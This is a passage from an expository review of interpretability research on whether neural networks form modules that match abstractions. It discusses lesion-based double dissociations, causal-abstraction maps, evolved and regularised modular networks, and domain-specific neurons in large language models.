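Researchers can also train the same design from several random starting points (seeds), use separate methods to find the modules and abstractions in each run, and compare the results. If the more modular runs also have cleaner abstractions, all three versions gain some support. If the abstractions stay the same while the modules differ, that counts against the identity version, though the interface version could survive if the different modules exchange the same messages. If modules and abstractions vary independently across runs, the shared-cause version's main prediction fails.

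Modularity and abstraction may both develop as a network improves, so a correlation between them could simply reflect how far training has progressed. Researchers should therefore compare runs with equal accuracy. They also need runs that differ in their modules or abstractions, because if every seed produces the same ones, researchers can't tell whether either would persist without the other.

### A double dissociation without two modules

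One patient with brain damage, known as CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Another, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Researchers have traditionally inferred from such a pair that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, got the same pattern from a network with no such modules by damaging a model that Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, had used to study reading disorders. The model pronounced written words by way of their meanings, and its designers had given abstract words fewer features of meaning than concrete ones. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that cutting connections on the path from letters to meaning mostly impaired abstract words. Cutting connections to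 the "clean-up" units, which pull a rough pattern of meaning towards that of a known word, mostly impaired concrete words. But random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, so two lesions of the same size in the same place could leave the model resembling patients with opposite impairments.

This result is a counterexample to the rule that a double dissociation between two kinds of word requires a module for each. It doesn't show that the network had no division of labour, since the two pathways had different effects on average. According to Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, he and Nick Chater had argued that fully distributed networks produce only one-way dissociations, unless they are so small that single neurons act as modules. Bullinaria considers his disagreement with Plaut more about terminology than conclusions.

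Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meaning usually impaired performance on abstract words, but at every level of damage some of the 100 simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units caused only concrete-word deficits, which they take as a sign of partial modularity. Their criterion for a double dissociation seems lenient, because it required only one patient with each pattern of deficit, and random variation among 100 patients could easily produce that.

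The severity of damage can create another false positive, which Bullinaria calls a resource artefact. Suppose two tasks depend on the same neurons, but as damage increases, performance on one declines early and then levels off, while performance on the other holds up at first and then collapses. A lightly damaged network will do better on the second task and a heavily damaged one on the first, even though neither task has neurons of its own. Averaging over many lesions at several levels of severity guards against both problems. Davies argues in *Double Dissociation* that separate modules are inferred as the best explanation, not the only possible one. On that view, a double dissociation is still evidence for modules, but its strength depends on how well the experimenter has excluded other explanations.

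### Transistors for Donkey Kong

Damaging parts of a system can also give a misleading answer when the system does have modules. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Its 3,510 transistors form well-understood modules, such as registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

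Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and in some cases only one. If one transistor is necessary only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, the pair meets the usual definition of a double dissociation.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game can survive the loss of an operation it doesn't need. Jonas and Kording expect the apparent specialisation not to generalise to other games. The experiment therefore shows that a part can be specific to one of a few tested behaviours without having anything to do with what distinguishes that behaviour. The experiment also failed to reveal the registers and the arithmetic unit, because each consists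 of many transistors and the experiment removed only one transistor at a time.

For the identity version, this means that a part whose removal stops the network from recognizing dogs, but not cars or teapots, may not be a dog module, because it might detect fur. The experimenter would also have to test cats, fur coats and short-haired dogs. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, because the behavior being tested would then have matched something a part of the chip does.

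### Maps that are too flexible

To transplant a variable's value, experimenters have to decide which activations correspond to the variable. When the variable isn't in a group of neurons, they use a map that rearranges the activation space, transplant one block of the rearranged values, and reverse the map. With a linear map, such as a rotation, they look for the variable in a subspace. The definition of causal abstraction requires interventions on the network and the algorithm to agree, but it doesn't require the map to be linear.

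Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit the test is empty. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons to match the steps of the algorithm in order;
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task has a reversible map under which every transplant gives the right answer. Each input produces a different pattern of activations, so the map can act roughly as a codebook that lists the value the algorithm's variable would have for each pattern. After the transplant, the map can translate the result into a pattern that makes the later layers produce the required output. This can work even if the variable plays no part in the network's own computation.

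The researchers then trained maps on real networks. One task gives a small network two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, an algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the network's third layer much worse than its earlier layers. With flexible maps, which were reversible neural networks, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested that the variables were in particular layers. Flexible maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

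In the task with names, flexible maps reached 100% on untrained language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. After training, only the two largest sizes could do the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

A suitable map is not always easy to learn in practice. None of the maps aligned the small network with a third algorithm, which copies the first item and then does the rest in one step, and the score stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. Linear maps also gave more sensible results in the 410-million-parameter model, where their score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did without any transplant, which suggests that even a linear map can learn some of the task by itself.

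The theorem is a problem for anyone who defends the identity or interface version by continually loosening the definition of a part. With no limit on the map, an experimenter could locate almost any abstraction in almost any network, so finding one would no longer support the conjecture.

### Controls

A convincing test of the conjecture would include at least these controls:

1. **An untrained network.** The experimenter should run the whole search again on a network with random weights and report the difference. This would have exposed the perfect scores on the task with names. An untrained network has no skill to lose, so the equivalent for a damage test is to remove random parts of the same size from the trained network.

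2. **Shuffled labels.** If the method still finds a "motion" part and a "colour" part after someone has shuffled the labels, it is inventing them. In the networks that judged motion and colour, shuffling reduced the average score of Saha and colleagues from 0.26 to 0.01.

3. **A limit on the map, fixed in advance.** Saha and colleagues compared their linear maps with random ones that stretched the activation space by the same amounts, and these scored below 0.001. They also tried pairs of tasks that share much of their computation. Even with the most favourable settings, the score never rose above about 0.05, compared with 0.47 or more for the unrelated pair. Reporting scores for a range of maps, from simple to complex, would also show how much of a result comes from the map.

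4. **Held-out concepts.** New sentences are not enough if they contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that it had not met in training, the score was low, although the map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Similarly, a dog module that someone found using terriers and spaniels should also work for poodles.

5. **Abstractions named before the search for modules.** With 100 parts and 1,000 candidate concepts there are 100,000 possible pairs, and a criterion that a random pair meets one time in a thousand would still produce about 100 matches. The experimenter should write down the concepts first and find the modules without using them. This restriction applies only to testing the conjecture. If modules reliably matched concepts that people had named in advance, researchers would have some reason to trust the same procedure when it returned a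 part that nobody had a name for.

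## Does training that makes a network modular also make it abstract?

With a small network, an experimenter can change one training condition and see whether modules and abstractions change together. Early experiments of this kind mostly measured modules.

### Goals that change in parts

Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small neural networks to detect objects on a "retina" four pixels wide and two pixels high. Certain patterns in the left four pixels count as a left object, and certain patterns in the right four as a right object. In one condition, the goal was always to determine whether there was a left object AND a right object. In the other, the goal switched every few training cycles between "left AND right" and "left OR right".

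The networks evolved with the fixed goal were not modular, while those evolved with the alternating goal developed one module for each side of the retina and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change when the goal did. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* adds that under a constant goal, even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that improve its performance and reduce its modularity. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives a mathematical model of the effect, which also suggests why evolution speeds up when goals vary in this way.

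The 2005 experiment measured modularity, using Q, but not abstraction. It probably contains an abstraction, though. The four pixels on each side can form 16 patterns, or 4 bits if all are equally likely, while the final part of the network needs at most 1 bit from each side. If the left module sends only that bit, its message is an abstraction under the interface version. But Q would be just as high if the module sent the same number of signals and they also carried details of the pattern. Transplanting the module's signals from a run with a different left object would distinguish the two cases.

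The 2022 team tried to repeat the experiment and got tangled networks with both the fixed and the alternating goal. It used a simpler rule than the original for choosing which networks became parents, and it left out Kashtan and Alon's second experiment, which evolved logic circuits. Trying other selection rules, mutation rates and population sizes made no difference. The team argued that an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon suggested shouldn't depend on such details. That is reasonable, but one failure with an altered procedure is only moderate evidence against the original result.

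The team had expected modules to help because they shrink the search. If a change of goal affects only one module with a tenth of the network's parameters, the optimiser has a tenth as many dimensions to explore. But the team then noticed that some non-modular networks happen to lie very close to a good solution for the other goal, perhaps closer than any modular network does. A single change of goal doesn't favour these networks, but repeatedly switching between the same two goals selects for the networks that handle that switch best. The team therefore proposed drawing at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-tasks, and never using any goal twice.

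Fine-tuning to the switch can't by itself explain the difference between the two experiments, because Kashtan and Alon also switched between the same two goals and did get modules. The team also left open the possibility that its procedure was unable to find the modular solutions at all.

### A price on connections

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune and colleagues (2013) used the same retina task but kept the goal constant. They compared networks selected for performance alone with networks selected for both performance and few connections. Penalizing connections made the networks more modular, and they also performed better after the same number of generations, although the best networks selected for performance alone outperformed the best networks selected for both. Alternating the goals as well as penalizing connections increased both modularity and the performance advantage.

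Clune and colleagues then changed the goal from AND to OR once, and the modular networks adapted faster. This is better evidence about abstraction than the 2005 result, because the networks could not have become fine-tuned to a change they had never been exposed to. The modular networks could reuse "left object" and "right object" for the new goal. However, a network with fewer connections also has less to rewire, so the comparison doesn't show whether the modules or the sparse wiring helped. The right control would be networks that were equally sparse but not modular.

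### Context and the dimension of the input

Some later experiments examined both modularity and abstraction. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) studied tasks in which the right response to a stimulus depends on context. A network might have to report an object's shape in one context and its colour in another.

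Johnston and Fusi use "abstract" for a geometric property of activations that machine-learning researchers call "disentangled". Shape is abstract in this sense if the activations for circles and squares differ in the same way whatever the colour, so that a classifier trained on red circles and red squares also works on blue ones. This is weaker than the definition of an abstraction as a summary, because the same activations may also encode colour along another direction.

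*When and why modular representations emerge* (2026) reports that specialised groups of neurons appeared only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning a few numbers could describe it. They did not require any constraint on the wiring. The modular networks had abstract representations and quickly learned related tasks and new kinds of output, while non-modular networks learned unrelated tasks faster.

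A hand-built network suggests why the dimension of the input matters. Let the shape s, the colour c and the context k each be 0 or 1, where k = 1 means "report the shape". No weighted sum of the three inputs gives the right answer every time, but two hidden neurons are enough:

n₁ = max(0, s + k − 1) and n₂ = max(0, c − k).

When k = 1, n₁ equals the shape and n₂ is 0. When k = 0, n₁ is 0 and n₂ equals the colour. The output is n₁ + n₂, and each neuron is a module for one context. Suppose the input instead has eight neurons, one for each combination of shape, colour and context. The output neuron can then connect directly to the four neurons for which the answer is 1, so the network doesn't need specialised neurons.

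In the hand-built network's shape context, a new task that depends only on shape needs just a connection from n₁, which will work for every colour. But a task that requires judging whether the shape matches the colour cannot be learned from these two neurons in that context, because neither carries the colour.

Johnston and Fusi conclude that modularity yields abstract representations, which would support the identity or interface version. But the low-dimensional input in the example is already abstract, since one number gives the shape whatever the colour. The form of the input could therefore be producing both the modules and the abstract geometry, as the shared-cause version predicts. In their earlier paper, *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, training on several tasks caused the abstract representations, which also fits the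 shared-cause version. A cleaner test would change the modularity while keeping the inputs and tasks the same.

### When neurons keep two variables apart

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out exactly when it is best for a network to represent two variables in separate neurons. Their theory covers linear autoencoders, which encode variables in the activations of neurons and then recover the variables from those activations. No activation may be negative, and the best network is the one that uses the least energy, measured by the squares of its activations and weights. They call a network modular if each neuron depends on at most one variable.

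The answer depends on the neurons' biases. Each bias must be large enough to keep the neuron's activation nonnegative for every input, and a larger bias uses more energy on every input.

In the earlier example of dog-likeness and brightness, suppose each variable is −1, 0 or 1. One network has a neuron for each variable. Another has a neuron for their sum and a neuron for their difference, both divided by √2 so that the weights have the same total energy as in the first network. The table gives the average energy of the activations.

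| Pictures in the data | Separate neurons | Sum and difference neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All nine combinations, equally often | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Only the five combinations in which at least one variable is 0 | 2.80 | 1.80 |

Each separate neuron always needs a bias of 1. With all nine combinations, some pictures have both variables at −1, so the sum neuron can fall to −2/√2 and needs a bias of 1.41. The difference neuron needs the same bias. The squares of the two biases add 4 to the energy, compared with 2 for the separate neurons. With only five combinations, neither mixed neuron falls below −1/√2, so a bias of 0.71 is enough for each and the squares add only 1. The two variables are uncorrelated in both sets of pictures, but the better design depends on whether their extreme values occur together.

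For two variables s₁ and s₂ with averages of zero, the exact condition for a modular optimum is that

(min[w₁s₁ + w₂s₂])² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights, where ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average of the product. (The signs of the variables are chosen so that neither reaches further below zero than above it.) With both weights equal to 1, the nine combinations give 4 > 2, which is true, and the five give 1 > 2, which is false. A simple case always satisfies the condition: every extreme of one variable occurs with every extreme of the other. The boundary is sharp, and in one of the researchers' datasets, removing a single point changed the best network from modular to mixed.

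They then tested whether the same pattern holds in nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. One network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. The hidden neurons separated the two answers only when activations were non-negative and energy was penalized. Removing corner combinations from the data made the neurons increasingly mixed. Correlating the two variables while keeping the corners had a smaller effect, even when it created the same mutual information between them.

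This is awkward for a purely information-theoretic account of modules. Two environments can have the same number of shared bits between their variables and still favour different divisions of labour, because a corner combination can be very rare and still matter. (The dependence on rare cases is partly a result of requiring perfect recovery of the variables. When Dorrell and colleagues relaxed this, the network ignored points of very low probability.)

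The experiment measures the match between neurons and variables directly, since its score is how much information each neuron carries about one variable when the others are known. But it tests only whether modules line up with single neurons. A search over subspaces would still find dog-likeness in the network with the sum and difference neurons, so missing corners are evidence against the identity version only if modules have to be groups of neurons.

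Requiring activations to be nonnegative seems to matter in other networks too. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes recurrent networks that reused the same pattern of activity for every task that needed it, such as a ring of stable states for remembering an angle. When activations had to be positive, clusters of neurons carried out these computations, and damaging a cluster caused selective deficits. This requirement may also explain why Saha and colleagues could separate tasks by groups of neurons in networks with softplus activations, which are always positive, but not in networks with tanh.

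Dorrell and colleagues also show how an experimenter can miss a module. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron came to encode one object. If an experimenter knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would seem to encode a mixture of those two.

### Noise that grows with activity

The firing of real neurons is more variable when their firing rate is higher. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, added this kind of noise to networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different function of one input. A network can solve this task without being modular, by mixing the inputs in earlier layers and separating them in later ones.

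With no noise, or with noise of constant size, the networks stayed tangled. When the noise grew with activity, the wiring split into four clusters, one for each function. The reason is visible in the error that a neuron's noise adds to the next layer, which is proportional to

(sum of squared outgoing weights) × |activation|^α.

If the noise has constant size, α is 0 and the total depends only on the weights. Replacing two separate neurons with their sum and difference then leaves the total unchanged, so the network gains nothing by separating them. If α is 1 or 2, the total also depends on activity, and mixing the neurons can raise it. Training with this expression as a penalty instead of adding noise produced the same modules. Tanh and another activation function that levels off produced less modular networks.

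The modules also followed the task's structure when it differed from the structure of the inputs. In one version, two of the functions needed mixtures of two inputs. The network mixed those inputs in its first layer and then kept four separate streams. When the task instead required mixing two results at the end, the network kept the streams apart until its last layer. The network therefore learned variables that no single input neuron supplied. The number of training examples it needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions.

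Qian and colleagues tested generalisation in a separate experiment, on networks that they had built to be modular. The target was a bell-shaped function of two inputs,

f(x₁,x₂) = exp[−2(x₁² + x₂²)].

During training, x₁ and x₂ always had the same sign, and in the test they had opposite signs. In the modular network, one block received only x₁, another received only x₂, and later layers combined their outputs. This network did nearly as well on inputs with opposite signs as on inputs with the same sign. A fully connected network did much worse, as did a control network that resembled the modular one but whose first hidden layer received both inputs.

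The outputs of the two blocks were quadratic functions of their inputs, so a block gives the same output for 0.5 and −0.5. It drops the sign, which doesn't affect the answer, and passes on the size, which does. This is a clear abstraction at an interface, although the designers had imposed only the modules. The shared-cause version does not predict this, so the result favours the other two versions. The failure of the control network suggests that a narrow channel isn't enough if the parts on the sending side are already mixed.

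This conclusion is limited because the designers gave the network a large hint by dividing it along the same line as the task, and they did not run the same test on networks that had become modular through noise or the penalty. The blocks also don't always learn the abstraction. In a variant of the experiment, two or three runs out of 20 ended with blocks that kept the sign of their input. These networks fitted the training data, where the signs always agreed, but failed on the new combinations. Their wiring was just as modular as the other networks' wiring, so a module does not guarantee an abstraction even when the task contains one.

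### Competition between groups of neurons

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained a network on photographs from 100 classes. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four groups and, for each photograph, switched off all but the most active group. One training penalty discouraged indecisive choices between groups, and another discouraged using some groups more often than others. Neither penalty used the class labels.

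The choice of group came to carry about 0.94 of a possible 2 bits of information about the class. In an ordinary network, the identity of the most active group carried 0.05 bits, and in a network trained with the clustering penalty of Golechha and colleagues it carried 0.07. Accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than in the ordinary network. Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. The choice of group is therefore a rough abstraction that keeps the kind of object and leaves out other details.

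It is less clear whether the groups are also better modules. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it used most, then removed one group at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on that group's classes with the drop on the other classes.

| Network and layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
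| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competition, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition increased the information about class 18-fold but barely changed how selective the damage was. The groups in the ordinary network are arbitrary blocks of neurons, so its difference of 10.6 points is a baseline for the apparent selectivity that comes from assigning classes to their most active group. Only the third layer clearly improves on this baseline.

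In another control, the experimenters kept all four groups on during training and left the penalties in place. Which group was most active still depended on the class, but accuracy fell when they then used that group alone. So a network can sort its inputs into meaningful kinds without having parts that process each kind independently, which is a problem for the identity version.

### Sparse weights and reusable parts

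Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) report a similar separation in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. Their networks received two binary numbers, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time, each in its own block of outputs. An L1 penalty, which pushes unimportant weights to zero, encouraged sparse wiring. Shi and colleagues silenced the weights one at a time to find which mattered for each computation, then kept only the important weights for one computation and tested what the network could still do.

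The penalty made the weights more specialised, mainly near the output. In the deepest hidden block, the median score for how concentrated a weight's importance is on one rule rose from 0.277 without the penalty to 0.883 with a strong one. The first block changed much less and still served several rules. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced larger and less selective sets of weights.

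Next, they computed a(a + b) without retraining by feeding a and the output of the set of weights for addition, a + b, into the set for multiplication. Computing a² and ab first and then adding them also worked. With a strong penalty, both methods matched or beat the original network on this rule. If a part still works when it is reused in a new arrangement, that is a good sign that it computes something general.

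But the recombination also worked without the penalty, although the sets of weights were then larger and more diffuse, so reusable operations didn't depend on compact modules. The test is also easier than it looks, because the training labels had already defined what one operation passed to the next. The network had learned to output a + b as a separate answer, and the experimenters rounded that answer to binary digits before passing it on. A harder test would be to recombine parts whose outputs the network had learned without labels defining them.

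### Modular wiring without specialised function

Many of these pressures act directly on the wiring and only indirectly on the function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured how much modular wiring makes the function modular too. They joined two sub-networks of 100 neurons each and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The whole network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each sub-network could recognise its own digit and needed from the other only whether its digit was odd or even, so the ideal message between them is a 1-bit abstraction of the digit.

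Béna and Goodman varied the share p of possible connections between the sub-networks, from a single connection in each direction to all 10,000. In this design,

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p),

which can't exceed 0.5. They measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a sub-network's output, behind a bottleneck of five neurons, to name its own digit or the other one. They searched for the 5% of weights that best supported recognising a given digit and counted how many lay in each sub-network. And they checked how similar a sub-network's activity stayed when one digit remained the same and the other changed.

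The bottleneck and correlation measures of specialisation began to rise only when Q was above 0.49, which means fewer than 100 connections in each direction. The weight-based measure rose earlier but stayed low until Q was about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, with about 1,800 connections each way, the sub-networks could have little or no specialisation.

This weakens any conclusion that rests on Q alone, including part of the case from the retina experiments. It also fits the interface version fairly well, because a hundred connections used over several time steps can carry far more than 1 bit. Wiring that looks sparse can therefore still let each sub-network receive information about the other's digit. Béna and Goodman did not examine the messages, so we don't know whether the most specialised networks sent only "odd" or "even".

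The later version of the study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, adds that specialisation appeared only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network's resources were tight. Specialisation also changed over time within the same network, depending on when information passed between the sub-networks and how much could pass at once. A sub-network may therefore count as a module at only some time steps.

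## Do large trained networks have modules for different kinds of task?

Researchers can choose a small network's task and change how it trains, but they usually can't do this with a large network. So they choose some functions in advance and look for the parts of the large network that perform them.

### Two copies of addition

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules with weight masks. They froze a trained network's weights and gave each weight a switch that kept it or set it to zero. Then they trained only the switches, using examples of a single function and a penalty for leaving weights on. The weights that stayed on were the module for that function.

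They tested for specialisation, where different functions depend on different weights, and for reuse, where a network uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function. To test specialisation, they trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output neurons for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between, so the networks were partly specialised.

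To test whether networks reuse weights for the same operation, Csordás and colleagues gave them four numbers, a, b, c and d, and trained them to report the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each sum had its own input and output neurons. In a recurrent network, the weights that the mask kept for a + b gave 100% accuracy on that sum and 1% on c + d, no better than guessing. When the researchers removed only those weights, accuracy on a + b fell to 2% and accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%. The network had learned addition twice, with separate weights for each sum. It had enough time steps to compute the sums one after the other with the same weights, but it still learned them separately, even when the researchers presented one pair of numbers at a time.

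This counts against the identity version of the conjecture. If the abstraction "addition" were one module, damaging that module would impair addition everywhere, but damaging either adder impaired only one of the sums. A defender could reply that the network never had a general concept of addition, only two skills that people would describe with the same word. In that case, the network has modules but lacks the abstraction that would unite them. The result also makes it harder to identify a network's concepts from its modules, because a search would find two parts without showing that they do the same thing. The interface version is less affected, since each adder may still pass on a clean sum, but the experiment did not test this.

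Whether two functions shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on how similar the functions were. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network would have to route different numbers to the same adder, and the weights that do the routing also transform the numbers. Shi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by doing the routing themselves when they recombined a network's addition and multiplication. Networks that Csordás and colleagues trained on short written commands also learned separate weights for particular combinations of commands, even when the same rules governed all the combinations.

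### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for specialised neurons on a much larger scale. They used 46 tasks from four domains, which they chose because each corresponds to a different network in the human brain:

- language, with 8 tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject;
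- formal reasoning, with 20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code;
- physical reasoning, with 9 tasks, such as judging whether an object will float;
- social reasoning, with 9 tasks, such as inferring how someone feels.

The six models had between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters and came from four families: Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama.

Every problem has two versions that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". To find out whether a neuron matters, an experimenter could transplant its activation from the alternative version into a run on the original. But these models have between 1.3 million and 2.5 million neurons of the kind the study covers, so testing them one at a time would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the result for all of them at once:

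attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes.

For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for "are" by 0.2. The neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores 0 if its activation is the same in both sentences or if it has no effect on the verb.

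The method assumes that effects grow linearly, which is only approximately true. It also scores each neuron separately, so it can miss neurons that back each other up. In the earlier circuit that takes the majority of three identical signals, each signal would score 0.

For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks as the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. All six models showed the same pattern. An algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone came close to reproducing the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

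Because the sets are equal in size, an overlap of 12.9% means that a task shares about 23% of its top neurons with a typical task in the same domain. In the smallest model, each task has 1,311 top neurons. Two tasks in the same domain share about 260 of them, two tasks in different domains share about 80, and two random selections of the same size would share one or two. So the domains are real groupings, but no domain has a fixed set of neurons that all its tasks use, and tasks in different domains also share far more neurons than expected by chance. The domains are also less distinct when more neurons are included. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

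Some of the overlap could come from similar wording, since physical problems mention materials and social problems mention people. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. Even with the best of four similarity measures, the groups scored only 0.39 for agreement with the domains. Being in the same domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for prompt similarity, but the effect was only about a third as large when they measured similarity with a model of sentence meaning as when they used simpler measures. These controls also didn't account for similar answers. Arithmetic tasks all require numbers and many social tasks require words for feelings, so some of the shared neurons may just help to produce those kinds of answer.

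### A smaller model for comparison

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language problems but for only 3% to 9% of the problems in the other domains. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, but GPT-2 did worse outside language because it usually gave the same answer to both versions.

Its neurons separated language from the other tasks but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, and the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on a model's ability to solve the tasks and doesn't simply result from the tasks or the method.

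That conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2 is an imperfect control. It is at least 190 times smaller than the other models, so it differs from them in size as well as ability. Attribution patching also has little to measure if a model ranks the same answer highest whichever version of a problem it is given. Saved copies of one large model from different stages of training would be a better comparison, because they would show whether the domains separate as the model learns to solve the problems.

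### Misleading neurons and removing them

Han and colleagues tested the estimates by changing the activations of the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when the tasks were in different domains. The table gives the results for each domain, with overlap in percent and accuracy losses in percentage points.

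| Domain of the changed neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference between the two kinds of loss was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning.

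The experimenters got these results by giving each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the problem, not by switching the neurons off. A model working on "86 + 15" therefore had neurons whose activations fitted "86 + 16", which pushed it towards the wrong answer. Transplanting activations gives better evidence that the model uses the information these neurons carry than that it needs these neurons, even though the results look like those of selective damage.

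Han and colleagues tested that separately in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, by replacing the activations with their averages, which removes the neurons' information without substituting false information. The loss on other tasks in the same domain was much smaller:

| Domain | Loss with misleading activations | Loss with average activations |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 |
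| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 |

The damage was still selective, since scores on tasks in other domains fell by only about 0.6 points. But the model lost only 1.8 points on physical reasoning without these neurons, so it can evidently do most of its physical reasoning with others. If there is a module for physical reasoning, it must be much larger than 0.1% of the neurons, and larger sets are less selective. When the experimenters gave misleading activations to the top 5% of neurons in the same model, scores fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

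They also zeroed the top 5% while the model answered an open-ended question about a rubber band left in a hot car. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Without its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation, but in only one example.

The causes of the separation are unclear. Dorrell and colleagues' small networks represented two variables in separate neurons only when activations had to be non-negative and training penalized energy use. Training for large language models doesn't penalize the number of active neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes the separation instead. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require grammar, deduction, and judgments about characters' motives and the physics of bullets. If the same neurons handled all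 of these, their signals could interfere, and learning in one domain could overwrite learning in another. This would explain why a network forms modules for kinds of task, but not why the modules would pass summaries to one another. The interface version concerns what passes between the domains, which the study did not measure.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

A search for specialised neurons will miss functions that occupy separate directions in the same group of neurons. Saha and colleagues therefore define three nested levels of modularity, each broader than the last.

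At the level of neurons, the search may only sort neurons into groups. At the level of rotations, it may first rotate the activation space, which preserves all distances and angles. At the linear level, it may also stretch and skew the space, as long as the change is reversible. A rotation is enough for the earlier pair of neurons that hold the sum and the difference of dog-likeness and brightness, because the directions for the two quantities are at right angles. If the second neuron instead held brightness alone, dog-likeness would be the first activation minus the second. The two directions would no longer be at right angles, so separating the quantities would require a search at the linear level.

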